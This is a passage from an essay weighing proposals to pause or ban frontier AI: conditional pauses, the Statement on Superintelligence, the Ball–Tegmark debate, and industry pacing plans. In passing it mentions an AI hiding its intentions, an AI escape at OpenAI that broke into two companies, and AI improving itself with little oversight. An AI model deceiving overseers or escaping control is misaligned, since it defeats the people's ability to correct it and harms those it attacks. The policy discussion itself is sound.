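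If the tests do work, a conditional pause does much less expected harm than an unconditional one, because it might never happen. In the earlier example, a ten-year pause led to 60 million deaths. If the pause had a one-in-five chance of being triggered, the expected toll would be 12 million. A legislature can therefore pass such a law on weaker evidence than it would need to stop everyone today. Someone who simply dislikes AI gets no pause from this law unless a system fails a test.

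The same contributor opposed campaigning to the public for any kind of pause, because a slogan of about five words is too short to state a condition, and because companies under public pressure might work on looking safe instead of being safe. A campaigner should take these reasons to expect harm seriously, but they don't show that she has no right to campaign.

### Pausing without an end date

Matthew Barnett, who had defended technological progress as a rule of thumb in his reply to Elmore, argued against an indefinite pause in the same debate. He was unsure about a short pause, but doubted that it would stay short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to abandon it altogether. Other moratoria have ended quickly, including one that scientists adopted in 1974 on some genetic engineering experiments,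 but Barnett expected an AI pause to become long-term, as Germany's did. He argued that an AI might hide its intentions, so nobody could strictly prove it safe within six months, and perhaps not within decades.

Barnett worried most about enforcement, because training gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find better methods. He cited estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months, at least in computer vision. If both trends continued through a ten-year pause, the cost would halve about 17.3 times, and a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $6,000. Hobbyists could afford that, and Barnett feared only a global police state could stop them all.

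The supporter of conditional pauses replied that governments could also ban research into better chips and methods, which would be easier than watching everyone. That would keep training expensive, but it would require stopping people from publishing ideas. A ban on publishing needs much stronger grounds than a ban on running a billion-dollar data centre. People might accept such a ban for two years in an obvious emergency, but they would need something close to proof to accept it with no end date.

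Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen. In 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting such a catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. There is more evidence now, including the escape at OpenAI, but that incident involved breaking into two companies, which is far short of killing everyone.

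A legislature could meet part of his objection by making the pause expire every two years unless legislators vote to renew it. Supporters would then have to show each time that the danger remained and that more delay would reduce it. Elmore declines to list conditions for ending a pause, but she could accept a rule like this because it doesn't commit anyone in advance to the outcome of a vote.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

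The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met.

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

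The signatories disagree about what they signed. One, a scientist writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the temporary pause the institute requested in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since the FDA makes companies wait for approval and we don't call that a ban on medicine. But the FDA has a procedure and regularly approves drugs, whereas nobody has worked out how scientists or the public would approve superintelligence.

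The prohibition ends only when both conditions hold, so it stays in place if scientists think the system might escape, even if the public is enthusiastic. The second condition means that public refusal, for any reason or none, is also enough to keep the prohibition in place, even if every scientist thinks the system is safe.

Suppose scientists agree that a superintelligent system is safe and would cure motor neurone disease, but most voters still find it creepy. Mill would object to blocking the system for that reason, because a patient could fairly ask what those voters would lose by letting her have the cure. Christiano, by contrast, thinks scientists can say whether a system will do what its makers intend, but citizens should decide whether they want a society with such a system in it.

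The best defence of the second condition is that it guards against concentrated power. "Controllably" doesn't specify who controls the system, and a system that reliably obeys one company could let that company dominate everyone else. Voters who refuse it for that reason are protecting their share in self-government, which can count as an interest under Feinberg's theory. This defence doesn't cover voters who merely find the system creepy, but a vote can't show which reason people had.

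One reader of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether any technology had ever met these conditions, "from fire to the printing press", and probably few did. But someone who disliked mobile phones could decline to buy one, so phone companies needed her agreement less than a company does when she can't avoid its product.

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, makes the stronger criticism that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban, since neither condition can be cleanly met and people could lift the ban only by deciding to ignore the conditions. This criticism would be much weaker if supporters said what share of which scientists makes a consensus and what kind of vote shows buy-in. Until they do, a developer can't know what would satisfy them.

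### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, called the Statement counterproductive. In an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander and others, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said he would have stayed silent if it had just read "we shouldn't do this ever". But the phrase "until proven safe" worried him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he assumed that the authors had added those conditions to win over people like Ball.

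Ball explained his reasoning in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that speculation can't establish whether a superintelligent system is safe, so someone has to build at least large parts of it and study them. If that work is illegal for everyone else, he argued, governments will have to license a special group to do it, and that group will have a monopoly, perhaps a global one, on the most powerful technology in the world. His own nightmare scenario was a tyranny of this kind.

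He also thought no legislature could define superintelligence without banning things people want. An AI might outdo everyone at mathematics, law and programming without being able or inclined to take over the world.

Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to show independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. He said the Statement was deliberately vague, and that people agreed child labour should end even though no one had yet settled how old a child is.

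The comparison with reactors is of limited help because nobody understands the parts of an AI model as well as engineers understand the parts of a reactor. That understanding lets engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators likewise check turbine blades and procedures instead of asking for proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark had calculated that a leading plan for controlling superintelligence would fail 92 percent of the time in his most optimistic scenario. No company could meet his standard with those odds, so for now the standard would amount to a ban.

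Ball used two examples to show why the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a model matter. In the first, the Supreme Court has to vote in public on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. Ball would not support that law, but he would not worry much about the results, because he expected the justices to clear a model like GPT-7 unanimously. In the second, a panel that includes union representatives has to decide whether the model would be good for the economy. Ball thought the panel might block a very beneficial model because some people would lose their jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had found that signatories had many different reasons for signing, including national security, workers' independence and the belief that engineers should not build a god.

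A legislature can prevent this by writing the permitted grounds for refusal into the law. If a regulator may refuse a system only because it might escape control or kill large numbers of people, a union that fears for its members' jobs has to lobby the legislature instead. But the Statement's second condition allows what Ball feared, because the public may withhold its support for any reason, including jobs or religion.

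Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that in a democracy, "the people are supposed to have an impulse", and the government should react to it. In the debate with Tegmark, he added that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and made it pass through deliberative bodies. Together, these remarks suggest that a legislative vote would test buy-in better than a poll, provided the legislature has heard from patients, workers and companies as well as from people who are afraid.

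### Banning AGI for good

A permanent ban on AGI is the hardest of the four demands to justify on grounds of danger, because the danger might not be permanent. If researchers learned how to make AGI safe in 2060, people would need another reason to keep the ban.

Someone who thinks AGI would make human life pointless has such a reason, since the objection would still apply to a perfectly safe system. Many countries forbid human cloning partly on similar grounds. But no legislature can stop a later one from repealing a ban, so a "permanent" ban lasts only as long as each generation chooses to keep it. A permanent ban is therefore less alarming than it sounds, provided it doesn't also destroy the knowledge or freedom people would need to reconsider it.

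People who want a conditional ban sometimes have to decide whether to campaign alongside people who want a permanent one. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes advice to do so even if you think a permanent ban is impossible. This is honest as long as each group says what it wants. The two groups will become opponents if the conditions are ever met, so a developer deciding whether to invest in safety research would like to know how many of today's campaigners would then let the company proceed.

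### Whose refusal counts?

The Statement does not specify which public has to agree. The Future of Life Institute polled Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity, but its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in Hardin's announcement that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that AI developers never had.

If most Americans vote to halt frontier AI, their government may stop American companies from developing it. Some patients in Peru will lose a cure as a result, but Peruvians have no general right to have Americans invent things for them. The government may also offer other countries a treaty or refuse to sell them advanced chips. Refusing to sell chips needs a stronger justification, because so few firms can make them that the refusal works almost like a ban.

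Whether Americans may demand that other countries pause AI depends on their reasons. If they merely dislike AI, they cannot demand that Kenya pause it, just as a vegetarian cannot demand that her neighbour stop eating meat. If an AI system in Kenya could escape and kill people in Ohio, they have a strong claim. Kenyans have the same claim against California, since the danger is much more likely to come from there. A country also has a claim if it fears that another will use AI to conquer it, but not if it fears only that its exports will become uncompetitive.

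This still leaves open who decides whether the danger is real. If every country may decide for itself, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If ten governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. But if every country has a veto, one country's mistake can block a safe system for everyone. If each of the ten has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it is blocked is also about 65 percent.

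A joint decision avoids both results, and one suggestion in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* is that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Such an agreement would make people elsewhere safer if the danger is real, but they would not have consented to it, and it would delay medicines they might need more than Americans do. Nozick's principle of compensation suggests that they would be owed something in return. The two countries could share the medical AI they already have and give other governments a vote on when the halt should end.

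### Limits proposed from inside the industry

Until 2026, campaigners outside the companies made most of the demands for limits. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that its own AI was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors with little human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

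"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter, followed on 28 July and asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. Mowshowitz gives its full text and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An early count found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed, so the letter is better evidence of what many senior people think than of what most employees think.

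The letter relies on a version of the argument that "it could hurt me". The signatories say there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country can safely slow down alone. They do not claim to have proof, and they need less of it because they are asking for a way to slow development, not for a slowdown itself. That explains how Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, could sign the letter nine months after attacking the Statement. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

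Some signatories went further. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, said that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, which is close to what Elmore has argued from outside. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thought the letter much too soft. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, he wrote, officials would close it at once. His comparison is fair about the danger, but people can usually take another bridge, while a patient waiting for a cure may have no alternative.

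In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a treaty that China obeyed would not let China build it first. The second is the argument that delay would postpone those benefits. The third matters most, because he adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". So Amodei accepts the principle behind a conditional pause but disagrees with campaigners about whether the condition has been met.

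He does want the law to slow companies down. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace frontier development as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is a short time to look for a danger that may be hidden in a model, but the delays show that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

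Apart from the charge of regulatory capture, critics have asked why Amodei should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Later that month, President Trump met AI leaders at the White House. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In his November plan, Amodei at least asks Congress to make rules that would bind Anthropic too, although Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a chilly reception outside the company.

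Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed two principles of their own on 30 November, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, which puts the burden of proof on developers, as Elmore had asked in 2023.

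The heads of OpenAI, a company trying to build the technology, have grounds for limiting it that go beyond physical danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both for building AI and for limiting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what we want, "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding. This worry is a form of "we do not want it", because a person can share it without believing that the system would ever hurt anyone. She may simply not want to live in a world that people no longer run.

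Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a company without adequate safeguards. But he is right to distrust limits that evolve, because they could rise whenever a company was ready to exceed them. The Statement would leave the decision to go further partly to the public, while neither of OpenAI's principles mentions public consent. If losing control of the future is a reason to limit AI, it is also a reason not to let a few companies agree on the limits among themselves.
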